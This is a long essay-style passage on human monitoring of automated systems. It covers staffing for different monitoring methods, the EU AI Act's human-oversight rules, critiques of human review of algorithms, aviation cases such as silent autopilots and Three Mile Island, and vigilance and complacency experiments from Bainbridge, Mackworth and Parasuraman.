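The model helps designers see their options, but it doesn't predict very well how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that models of this type may not describe what operators of complex systems do. Engineers can also misread the scale. In a talk recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings complained that her students take the levels literally and try to build a "level five" system, although one mission may need several levels. She also described a small experiment with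 an army drone. Supervisory control helped in normal conditions. In a simulated accident it slowed people down, but it did no worse than manual control.

### Four ways to keep watch

Organisations use "monitoring" for several quite different jobs, and the staff they need depends on which one they mean.

Continuous watching, which the operator was doing at two in the morning, can reveal a fault in time to act, even if the machine has no alarm for it. It is also the most tiring and expensive method. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one seat takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. If two operators relieved each other every half hour to stay within Cummings's limit for concentration, the waterworks would need 8.4 people. Experiments on vigilance and complacency, described in a later section, suggest that even a rested watcher may miss a rare fault.

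Another method is to have the machine request an operator's help when it needs it. One operator could then serve ten waterworks. If each sent two requests in an eight-hour shift and each request took 12 minutes, she would be busy for four hours and have four spare for overlapping requests. Robotaxi companies use a form of this called remote assistance. But the machine must detect that it needs help. The controller with the burst main would not have requested it, because its tank was at the right level. When a request does come, the operator has to work out what is happening from scratch.

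Requiring approval before each action gives the human monitor the firmest control, since nothing happens until she agrees. It suits actions that can wait, such as most changes in the chlorine dose, but not a controller that corrects a pump every second. If the software proposes 40 changes in a shift and each deserves five minutes, checking them takes 200 of the operator's 480 minutes. At 120 proposals it would take 600 minutes, so she would have to delay changes or approve some without checking them properly.

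Sampling decisions afterwards requires the fewest people and no fast reactions. A supervisor carefully checks some of last month's decisions. If 1 decision in 100 is wrong and the supervisor checks 50, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes a sample of about 300. Sampling can reveal a slow decline in accuracy that nobody would notice from case to case, but it finds errors too late to prevent immediate harm, such as people drinking unsafe water.

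Many organisations combine these methods according to the stakes. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose doing the same for AI. They would let a system make routine decisions alone, as in data entry, require human supervision of its proposals where the risk is moderate, as in online content moderation, and leave the final decision to a person where the risk is high, as with surgical robots.

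### Why lawmakers want a person involved

Laws on automated decisions tend to call for human involvement. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automatic means, fourteen emphasized human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact.

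Green connects the preference for human monitors with an old dilemma in public administration. Officials should apply the same rules to everybody but also respond to individual circumstances. Algorithms are meant to make decisions consistent, and a human reviewer seems to restore room for judgement. People affected by a decision can also appeal to the reviewer. Human review is probably attractive to legislators too, because they can require it without settling how accurate each kind of algorithm must be.

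The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, policing and safety components in the water supply, and Annex I covers products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys and lifts. *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to design these systems, including their displays and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

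The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, a compliance guide, states that the design must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, intervene, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

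Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

EU legislators postponed these rules in 2026. Article 14 now applies to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to the products in Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

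The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, and its duty on providers to encourage awareness of the bias may be hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act concentrates on this duty and gives too little weight to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how much time the person reading it has for each case.

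In addition to human oversight, the Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against these "feedback loops".

Suppose a hospital follows up only the scans that its tumour-finding program flags, and the manufacturer then retrains the program on the results. Scans with missed tumours are labelled healthy in the new data, so the next version learns to miss such tumours too. A radiologist who checks one flagged scan at a time is unlikely to notice this. Article 15 makes the developers responsible for addressing it.

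### When the monitor cannot do the job

Green concludes that most of the 41 policies rest on an assumption that the evidence contradicts. He reviewed research on how people use algorithmic advice and found that they often accept it when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. Police in London, for instance, thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States regularly overrode risk scores, often to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning did not reliably help and sometimes made people trust bad advice more.

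Green also objects that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. He argues that the promise of human review makes officials and the public more willing to accept a poor algorithm. He would require an agency to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using the algorithm.

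Green's evidence is strongest for predictions about people, where a reviewer may have little information beyond what the algorithm used and may never learn the right answer. The waterworks operator, by contrast, could send someone to look at Mill Lane. He mentions a similar exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green leaves open whether human oversight can be improved. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion has helped in some experiments, and training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

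A monitor who can't prevent an accident may still get the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main historical example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water to the steam generators. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

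Newspapers blamed human error, and the president's commission stressed it too but also found problems throughout the system. Elish points to poor displays, managers who had let the pipe trouble continue for weeks, and testing routines that cut corners to save money. Advocates of self-correcting machines can also cite the accident, since the emergency pumps had started automatically and people stopped them. The operators were like someone watching the heated room's stuck thermometer from another building.

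Green describes a more recent case of misplaced blame. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, who faced discipline. The chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, but he and his department had still chosen to use it.

These cases weaken the claim that a human monitor makes an organisation answerable, because the monitor may be the only one held responsible. Defenders of monitoring can reply that responsibility should fall on whoever had control. Liu and Xu argue that meaningful human control requires a person to understand how the system reaches its decisions and to have an effective way to intervene. A doctor whose corrections the software overrules would lack the second. Investigators can apply the same test after an accident by establishing what the monitor could see, how much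 time there was and what the controls allowed. If the monitor could not have prevented the accident, responsibility falls on whoever designed the job or chose the system.

Some organisations may want the appearance of a monitor more than the protection. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word to mean mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. They model the word on "greenwashing", the use of flattering environmental claims. The law can encourage humanwashing when a rule applies only to "solely" automated decisions, because a company can try to escape the rule by having somebody glance at each decision.

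Wilson and colleagues think that the word "loop" adds to the confusion. It is accurate in Sheridan's diagram, because measurements go up to the person and commands come back down to the machine. A program that scores job applicants has no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping somebody in the loop just means keeping them informed, so a company can describe an employee as "in the loop" even if that employee receives the scores but has no time or power to change them. Wilson and colleagues argue from language and earlier research and do not measure how common this is.

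A review by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering more than a hundred studies, found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Many supporters of monitoring hope for the opposite, and Sheridan wrote in *Automation* that some combination of people and machines works better than either alone. In the review, combinations fell short most clearly on decisions, and when the AI was better than the people to begin with. When the people were better, adding the AI tended to help. The comparison is demanding, since a combination can do worse than the AI alone and still beat an unaided person. Even so, nobody can assume that adding a monitor to a good machine will improve it.

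### Testing the monitor

All three critics in effect ask for evidence that the monitor makes a difference, and Wilson and colleagues would ask anyone who mentions a human in the loop for the same evidence. Defenders of monitoring can accept that demand and treat oversight as a function of the whole system. Engineers can then specify and test it like any other function.

Such tests are not yet routine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper, observes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle requirements like Article 14's. It is harder for an inspector to check that the person overseeing a system will recognise when to press the stop button than to check that the system has one.

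For a fuller test, the organisation would first list the faults that the monitor should catch, the evidence that would reveal them and the time available. It would then stage those faults during ordinary work, or in a realistic simulator, and count how many the monitor caught in time. It would also count how often the monitor interfered with a machine that was working properly.

The value of human monitors depends on both how many dangerous decisions they catch and how many sound ones they block. Suppose the waterworks' software proposes 10,000 changes to the chlorine dose over several months, and 20 of them are dangerous. If the operators catch 15 of the 20 but also reject 1 per cent of the 9,980 sound proposals, they block about 100 useful changes. Their checking is worthwhile only if letting a dangerous dose through does more than about seven times as much harm as blocking a good one.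 This is almost certainly true for drinking water. For the judges in Green's review, a wrongly rejected recommendation could keep someone in jail, so the same detection rate might not justify the overrides.

The results can also show what to change. If the operators miss dangerous doses because the screen hides a reading, the designers can move the reading. If they miss doses late in the shift, the manager can shorten the shift or reduce the number of approvals. If neither change helps, the organisation has grounds for improving the software or taking it out of use, as Green also recommends.

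A test with staged faults will probably overstate how well monitors catch real ones. To collect enough results in a reasonable time, the organisation has to stage faults far more often than real ones occur, and people who have just caught one fault are likely to be watching for the next.

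## The case for machines that keep people informed

Monitors can also miss a fault because the machine shows no sign of it. In that case, shorter shifts and better training would not help much. Norman thought this caused many of the difficulties in aircraft. Critics in the 1980s blamed accidents on "overautomation", which took pilots out of the control loop and let their skills fade. Norman accepted most of that description, but he thought pilots could safely give up control if they kept receiving information.

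Pilots flying by hand get the information as a by-product. A pilot who has to hold the wheel to one side to fly straight can feel that something is wrong. When an autopilot holds the wheel instead, the pilot loses that feeling, and designers had put little in its place. Norman compares this to a paper mill that Shoshana Zuboff described. Its operators used to walk the floor, where they could smell, hear and feel the process. Later they sat in a soundproof, air-conditioned control room, where they learned less from the meters than they had on the floor.

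Norman thought the problem with autopilots was their intermediate level of intelligence. They could take over work from people but could not handle every abnormality or keep the crew informed as a colleague would. He wanted designers to make them either less intelligent or more so.

A less intelligent autopilot might use only a small part of the available control before handing back to the pilots. They would meet each problem while it was still small, but they would have to take over more often and would lose some of the benefits of automation, which Norman agreed had saved fuel and reduced accidents. A more intelligent autopilot would keep correcting and tell the crew that it was correcting more than usual. Norman leaned towards the more intelligent autopilot because he concluded that the automation of his day was "not powerful enough". He added that a machine that could handle every situation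 would not need an operator or have to report to one.

### Three flights

Norman uses the China Airlines 747 with the failing engine as an example of a machine that hid a problem until it was too late. The engine lost power slowly, and the autopilot turned the control wheels to compensate. According to Norman, the crew did not have enough time to work out the cause and act once the autopilot reached its limit.

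Another crew was luckier, and their captain described the flight in a voluntary report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, dated February 1987. Shortly after they levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the number 3 tank was losing fuel, although all three engines were drawing from number 2. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing. While he was away, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. He had the first officer disconnect the autopilot, and the aircraft began to roll. The second officer came back and said that fuel was pouring from the wing. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

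The autopilot had been turning the wheel in front of the pilots, so in one sense they had the information all along. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, where the second officer also failed to notice the wheel, even though he had read the report of the leak. Other cockpit work distracted him, and the wheel's position turned out to be a faint clue.

The remaining case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while approaching an airport on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, killing the captain and seriously injuring the first officer and six passengers. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack, and did not answer when the first officer told him they were too low. The first officer thought little of the silence, because the captain rarely answered such calls and often flew low. The captain was also president of the airline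 and had just hired him.

The accident investigators cited a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. The other pilot took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and first officers were very reluctant to take control.

Norman uses the Cape Cod crash to argue that silence is dangerous whether it comes from a machine or a person. The crash supports his argument, but it also shows a limit to his remedy. The investigators thought the steep glide path, rapid descent and high airspeed should have worried the first officer. He had useful readings but also a strong social reason not to act on them, so a better display would have solved only part of the problem.

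### An autopilot and a first officer

Norman uses a thought experiment to separate the effects of automation from those of silence. In the first case, a captain hands control to the autopilot and an engine begins to lose power. The autopilot compensates, and the crew notices only by chance. In the second, the captain gives up just as much control, but to the first officer, who flies by hand. The first officer would probably remark that the aircraft needed more and more correction and wonder aloud why, so the crew would "almost definitely" have found the problem much earlier.

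The fuel leak gives this some support. The second officer did not know why the fuel level in the number 3 tank was falling, but mentioning it was enough to start a search. A machine's report could therefore be useful without a diagnosis, which makes the designer's task easier.

On Cape Cod, however, the first officer did speak up. The exchange failed because the captain was often silent, so his silence didn't alert the first officer. Norman argues that a crew whose pilots made and answered the required calls as equals would have discovered the incapacitation. His imaginary first officer belongs to such a crew, and also feels the pull of the wheel, remembers how an ordinary flight feels and can wait for a quiet moment to mention a small oddity. Designers would have to build each of those abilities into an autopilot.

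Norman planned a formal experiment to compare the two arrangements, but his paper includes no results from it. He also chose his three cases to illustrate the argument. They make it plausible that earlier reports would have helped those crews, but they can't show how often autopilots' silent corrections lead to trouble, because autopilots make them on uneventful flights too.

### Wrong, strong and silent

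Woods, who explained brittleness as a shortage of remaining capacity, calls the machines that worry him most "wrong, strong, and silent". The controller in the heated room with the stuck thermometer fits this description. It is wrong because its response would suit a cold room, but the room is hot. Woods calls such automation literal-minded because it cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the actual world. The controller is strong because it can run a 2,500 W heater without anyone's approval, and it is silent if nothing shows the occupant what it is doing.

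In a cockpit, strength can include the power to change modes, the settings that determine the automation's goal. Some systems switch modes by themselves, going beyond the pilot's last instruction. If the display doesn't make the switch obvious, the aircraft may do something the crew didn't expect, which human-factors researchers call an automation surprise. Woods thinks the danger is growing as organisations give machines more authority.

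Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two properties that would make such machines safer. Observability means people can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability means they can redirect it easily when they see a need.

Norman's argument is mostly about observability, which is of little use alone. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, give the example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to override it. Two of these aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The pilots could tell that the nose was going down but could not make the automation stop.

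A machine that is wrong may also be unable to report its mistake. Norman's autopilot had, in effect, a measure of how hard it was working. The controller with the stuck thermometer has no measurement that would reveal its mistake, so any message it sends will repeat it. Jalaeian and colleagues therefore recommend displays that put the machine's interpretation next to other information about the world, so that people can see the mismatch. They mention a driverless car with mud on its sensors, which may register a clear road as full of obstacles. A screen with only the software's map of obstacles would mislead a remote supervisor. If the screen also showed the smeared camera picture, the supervisor could probably guess what had happened.

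### A gauge of remaining control

For the 747, the most useful quantity to display would have been how much control the autopilot had left. The heading could not show this because the autopilot was keeping the heading steady. As an invented example, suppose the autopilot can turn the wheel at most 20 degrees, and the fading engine requires 2 more degrees every minute. The time left in minutes is the number of unused degrees divided by 2.

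| Minutes since the engine began to fade | Wheel position | Control left | Time left at the current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4° | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 5 | 10° | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 8 | 16° | 20% | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 20° | none | none |

An ordinary alarm might sound when the autopilot has used 80 per cent of its control, which would leave the crew 2 minutes. The slowest pilots in United's study needed 4, but they faced a different emergency, so the comparison is rough. A crew that noticed the trend on a gauge after 5 minutes would have 5 more to find the cause, reduce the load on the autopilot or get ready to fly by hand.

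The estimate of time left assumes that the engine keeps losing power at the same rate. If the rate doubled after 5 minutes, the remaining 10 degrees would be used up in 2½ minutes instead of 5. The gauge also would not show the cause. A fuel leak could make the wheel creep to one side too, so the crew would still have to check the engines and the tanks.

A more serious objection is that the wheel in an aircraft was already such a gauge, and the pilots with the fuel leak overlooked it for a while. The display would have to attract attention. Jalaeian and colleagues offer a scale for judging how strongly it should do so. At the lowest level, the machine displays nothing. At successively higher levels, it displays information neutrally, highlights part of it, recommends something, interrupts until the user acknowledges a message, blocks further work until the user meets some condition, or takes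 control.

A plain dial on the 747's panel would count as displaying. Turning the dial amber when the correction rose well above its level at the start of the flight would count as highlighting, and is close to a signal Norman suggests for the fuel leak. A message to check the right engine would count as recommending, and would mislead the crew if the cause were a leak. Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to use the least assertive method that will work, because strong but misleading interventions can badly harm people's performance.

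Their advice comes from a set of 14 rules for "joint activity", meaning work that people and machines do together. They drew the rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them after 21 practitioners tried them out. They say the rules still need testing in practice.

### Advice from a program outside its competence

One experiment measured what happens when the information a machine gives people includes bad advice. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms with the help of a computer program. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines. Each pilot used one of three versions of the program, with ten pilots to a version, and all worked through the same four problems in the same order.

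All three versions of the program displayed the weather and calculated the fuel and time for any route the pilot drew. They differed in whether and when they also proposed routes. The program treated the weather forecast as certain. In the third problem, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, this led it to propose an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms, even though the storms could easily have grown and merged and a western route was safer.

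| Version | When the program proposed a route | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | Never | 1 of 10 |
| Advice on request | After the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic advice | At the start of the problem | 4 of 10 |

With only ten people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 4 to 1 or wider about three times in ten, even if the versions made no difference. The advice itself also varied, along with its order. The automatic version always opened with the eastern route because it looked for a path with no turbulence or rain. A pilot who requested advice and allowed a little of each got the western route. Part of the difference may therefore come from the advice being better, not from its coming later.

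The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and their remarks explain more than the totals do. Those with automatic advice did not accept it blindly. Nine of the ten worked out detailed alternatives in more than one direction, compared with five of those who only sketched and three of those who could request advice. Several drew the western route and rejected it solely because it had moderate turbulence towards the end. They then fell back on the eastern route without examining it as critically. Layton and colleagues found that pilots who received the program's suggestion reasoned less about forecast uncertainty, or not at all. One chose the eastern route but said afterwards that he would have preferred the western one.

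Withholding the advice also led some pilots to choose worse routes. In another problem, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, a northern detour had tailwinds and a southern one had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots without advice went south, compared with one of the other twenty. The southern route used about 3 per cent more fuel and took 8 minutes longer. Three of the ten without advice never looked at the map of the winds, although it was available. On the way to San Antonio, one pilot without advice flew all the way around the storms to the east, using 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required.

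The researchers ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith et al. (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's thinking can change how they see the situation and judge the alternatives. This fits Green's point that it can help to have people decide first.

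The lesson for Norman's position is to be careful about what kind of information a machine offers. A report such as "I am correcting more than usual" leaves the crew to work out the reason, whereas a recommended route gives them an answer, and they may then judge other answers against it. Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They also suggest a warning when a proposed route passes too close to developing weather. They did not test either idea, and they caution that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and overlook a better one.

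### What information costs

Norman himself raises the objection, when he discusses alarms, that every report takes up some of the attention it is supposed to help. Each instrument typically had a single threshold and a buzzer or message that went off whenever a reading crossed it. With many instruments and unreliable thresholds, crews got a stream of warnings. Most of these can be false when faults are rare, and a later section works through the arithmetic.

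Norman wanted machines to report continually and unobtrusively, the way a good crew talks in the ordinary course of work. He admitted that nobody knew how to make a machine do this. He wrote that attempts so far had either given too little information or produced a "back-seat driver".

Silent gauges also take up attention. Suppose a cockpit had 30 gauges, each showing how much control one automatic system had left. If a pilot needed two seconds to read each gauge, checking them all would take a minute. Doing so every five minutes would take up a fifth of the pilot's time, and nearly all the gauges would read normal. A summary display would be quicker to read, but its designer would have to decide in advance which readings to combine, and the combined reading might hide an unforeseen fault. Layton and colleagues saw a version of this problem even with a modest set of displays. Some pilots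 planned the start of a flight from the forecast map, apparently without realising that it did not show the current weather.

Research on "transparency", meaning displays that show what automation is doing and why, has produced mixed results. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir as evidence that well-designed displays can make people more aware of a situation without adding to their workload. But it also cites an experiment on vibrating car seats that found a trade-off between how fast drivers reacted and how steadily they steered. Green's review also found that explanations could backfire.

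Wang and colleagues tested whether information takes less attention when people receive it by touch. Eighteen volunteers at Cranfield University in England monitored a simulated driverless car and a simulated drone. In each trial, up to three other vehicles converged on theirs, and the volunteers had to report how many there were, where they came from and in what order. They relied on screens, a vest that vibrated on the side a vehicle was approaching from, or both. After each trial they rated their own awareness and workload.

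| Display | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

The volunteers rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, even when the screens were switched off. With the drone, adding the screens to the vest did not raise the average score. The form of the information seems to have mattered more than the amount, which is encouraging for designers who worry about overload. The workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays, but the study was too small to rule out a difference. The researchers calculated that it had only a 39 per cent chance of detecting one as large as they observed.

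The awareness score also needs careful interpretation, because it adds people's ratings of their understanding and available attention, then subtracts their rating of how demanding the situation was. With the drone, the vest alone raised the score by 5.5 points over the screens. About 3.3 of those points came from lower ratings of demand and only about 2 from better understanding, so much of the gain came from the task feeling easier. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this questionnaire tracked people's confidence more closely than their actual knowledge.

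The simulation also gave the vest the correct location of every hazard, information that real equipment may lack. A vest connected to a faulty sensor could direct its wearer's attention the wrong way, much as the flight-planning program did. In every trial, a hazard arrived after about ten seconds and a sound announced it, whereas a pilot with a gauge of remaining control might see it read normal for years.

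## Can people notice a rare failure and take over in time?

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that years of watching normal readings leave operators less and less able to take over. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mostly about chemical plants and similar industries, where operators watched automatic controllers and stepped in when something went wrong. Designers who thought operators unreliable had automated whatever they could and left them the rest, including the rare emergencies. The designers had often given little thought to how operators would cope with these tasks.

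### What operators lose by watching

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments and have it settle quickly, while a beginner misjudges the corrections and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to correct and when. An operator who has spent a few years watching a controller may therefore handle the plant like a beginner again. Operators also take over when the plant is already malfunctioning, so they have to work out which swings come from the fault and which from their own corrections.

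Operators' knowledge of a plant fades too, because people recall quickly only what they use often. They learn how the plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act within a minute of an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

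*Ironies of Automation* reports no new experiment, but a 2014 test of airline pilots by Stephen Casner and colleagues supports part of its argument. Sixteen pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with various amounts of automation switched off. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display. But all of these pilots had learned to fly by hand, so the test could not settle Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators.

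The computer works too fast and weighs too many variables for anyone to follow each step, so the monitor can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge's most awkward point is that whoever installed the computer did so because they did not trust human judgement on that question. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". Green later raised a similar objection to making people check an algorithm that outperforms them. Both objections are weaker when the monitor has separate evidence, as the waterworks operator did.

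Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, as the autopilot of the China Airlines 747 did. A slow decline gives people time to react only if they notice it, so Bainbridge thought automatic systems should "fail obviously" and disagreed with engineers who want them to degrade gracefully. She also wanted these systems to check for unusual movements in the variables they control, much as Norman later asked of autopilots.

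### Matching the response to the time available

Bainbridge did not conclude that people should never take over. She proposed that designers first ask how quickly a failure becomes dangerous.

| Time before serious harm | Who should respond |
|---|---|
| A few seconds | The machine. If no reliable automatic response exists and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. |
| Longer, but too short for working out the problem | A person using heavily practised responses, with the machine taking any actions that do not fit into the time |
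| Several minutes | A person, who can first find out what is happening |

A machine should shut itself down when doing so is simple and causes little disruption. A heater can switch off, but an aircraft in flight has to stay under control.

The middle row of the table calls for expensive training. Operators can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic simulator, and they have to keep practising. Instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended training people in general strategies for solving problems. Operators get this practice every day at a plant with frequent alarms, but a plant that almost never needs them to step in may have to spend the most on training. Reliable automation may therefore save less money than it first appears to.

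### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge drew her evidence on the limits of attention from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial once a second for two hours. Twelve times each half hour, or once in 150 movements, it jumped two steps and they had to press a key. They missed about 16 per cent of these double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second. The rate then stayed roughly level.

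Bainbridge, like Cummings, put the limit of effective attention at about half an hour. Mackworth's volunteers did somewhat better, still catching nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. But they had 24 jumps an hour to practice on, while a person monitoring good automation may see only one failure a year.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the effect of rarity in 2005 by asking people to search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 picture in 100 did.

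Raja Parasuraman, who helped devise the model for dividing work between people and machines, studied what changes when a machine usually detects the fault first. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), he, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults three jobs on a simplified flight simulator: keeping a target centred with a joystick, pumping fuel between tanks, and supervising an automatic system that monitored four gauges.

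Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges moved off centre. The automation usually lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

One group had automation with constant reliability, which caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of the group and 9 for the other half. The second group's automation alternated between those two rates. After a few blocks, people with the alternating automation were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives the averages as 82 per cent with alternating automation and 33 per cent with constant automation.

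The researchers were surprised that it made no significant difference whether the constant automation caught 14 faults or 9. Predictability seems to have reduced people's vigilance more than good performance did. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The group accustomed to constant automation improved, but still detected fewer faults than the other group.

The people behind these figures also had two other tasks, and were told to concentrate on those, the joystick and the fuel, while still catching whatever the automation missed. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) also reports an experiment in which the gauges were the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So calling the first result "complacency" may be a little unfair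 to the participants, since it makes sense to pay less attention to the one job of three that a machine is doing.

An employer could conclude that monitors should have no other duties. That is expensive, and the experiments can't show that such a person would stay alert through months without a missed fault, because they lasted only a couple of hours and had several missed faults in every session.

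### Ten minutes of manual control

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy later tried something similar on the same kind of simulator. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), participants supervised an automated display of engine status through three 30-minute sessions, again while steering and managing fuel.

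For the first 40 minutes, every group detected few of the automation's failures. The researchers then had one group run the engine display by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly did this. Both groups then detected significantly more failures than people whose display stayed automated. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual period, so it doesn't show how often an employer would have to repeat it.

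Short breaks from manual work do little harm to performance when people return to it. In another experiment from the 1992 report, people did a task by hand for ten minutes, watched the computer do it for ten and then took it back. They went through this cycle four times, and the researchers found no lasting loss of performance when people resumed the task. While watching, though, people reported only 25 to 50 per cent of the small irregularities that the researchers had put into the automation, depending on the task. The experiment was too short to test the fading of skills that Bainbridge described, which happens over months and years.

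Designers can also leave a person one part of an automated task. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) had 12 pilots fly a simulator while watching a panel of lights and gauges and attacking targets on the ground. In one condition the computer found, identified and fired at each target, and in another it left only the firing to the pilot. The pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges when they still had to fire, although Hancock had expected full automation to free them for their other work. This was possibly because he had told them to count the targets the computer destroyed, so under full automation they had to watch the targets instead of firing at them.

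### Does more automation make a failure worse?

The experiments so far compared particular arrangements. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a broader pattern, drawn from a 2014 analysis that pooled 18 experiments. In this pattern, a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the machine works but makes it worse when the machine fails. This is called the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder.

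The analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by people's results, then scored how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 to +1. More automation went with better routine performance, averaging +0.51 over 16 experiments, and with worse manual performance after the automation failed, averaging −0.34 over nine. It also went with poorer awareness of the situation, though this link was the weakest, at −0.29.

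The pattern looked much stronger in the six experiments that compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose an action. Their average for performance after a failure was −0.90, but that figure is fragile because only two of the six measured how well people did by hand after a failure. People often treat the result as a reason to leave decisions to humans, and Layton's flight-planning experiment points the same way.

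Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the 18 experiments used students on laboratory tasks. Only four used anyone else, and those four show little sign of the pattern. Air traffic controllers, for example, did equally well with more and with less automation, both before and after it failed.

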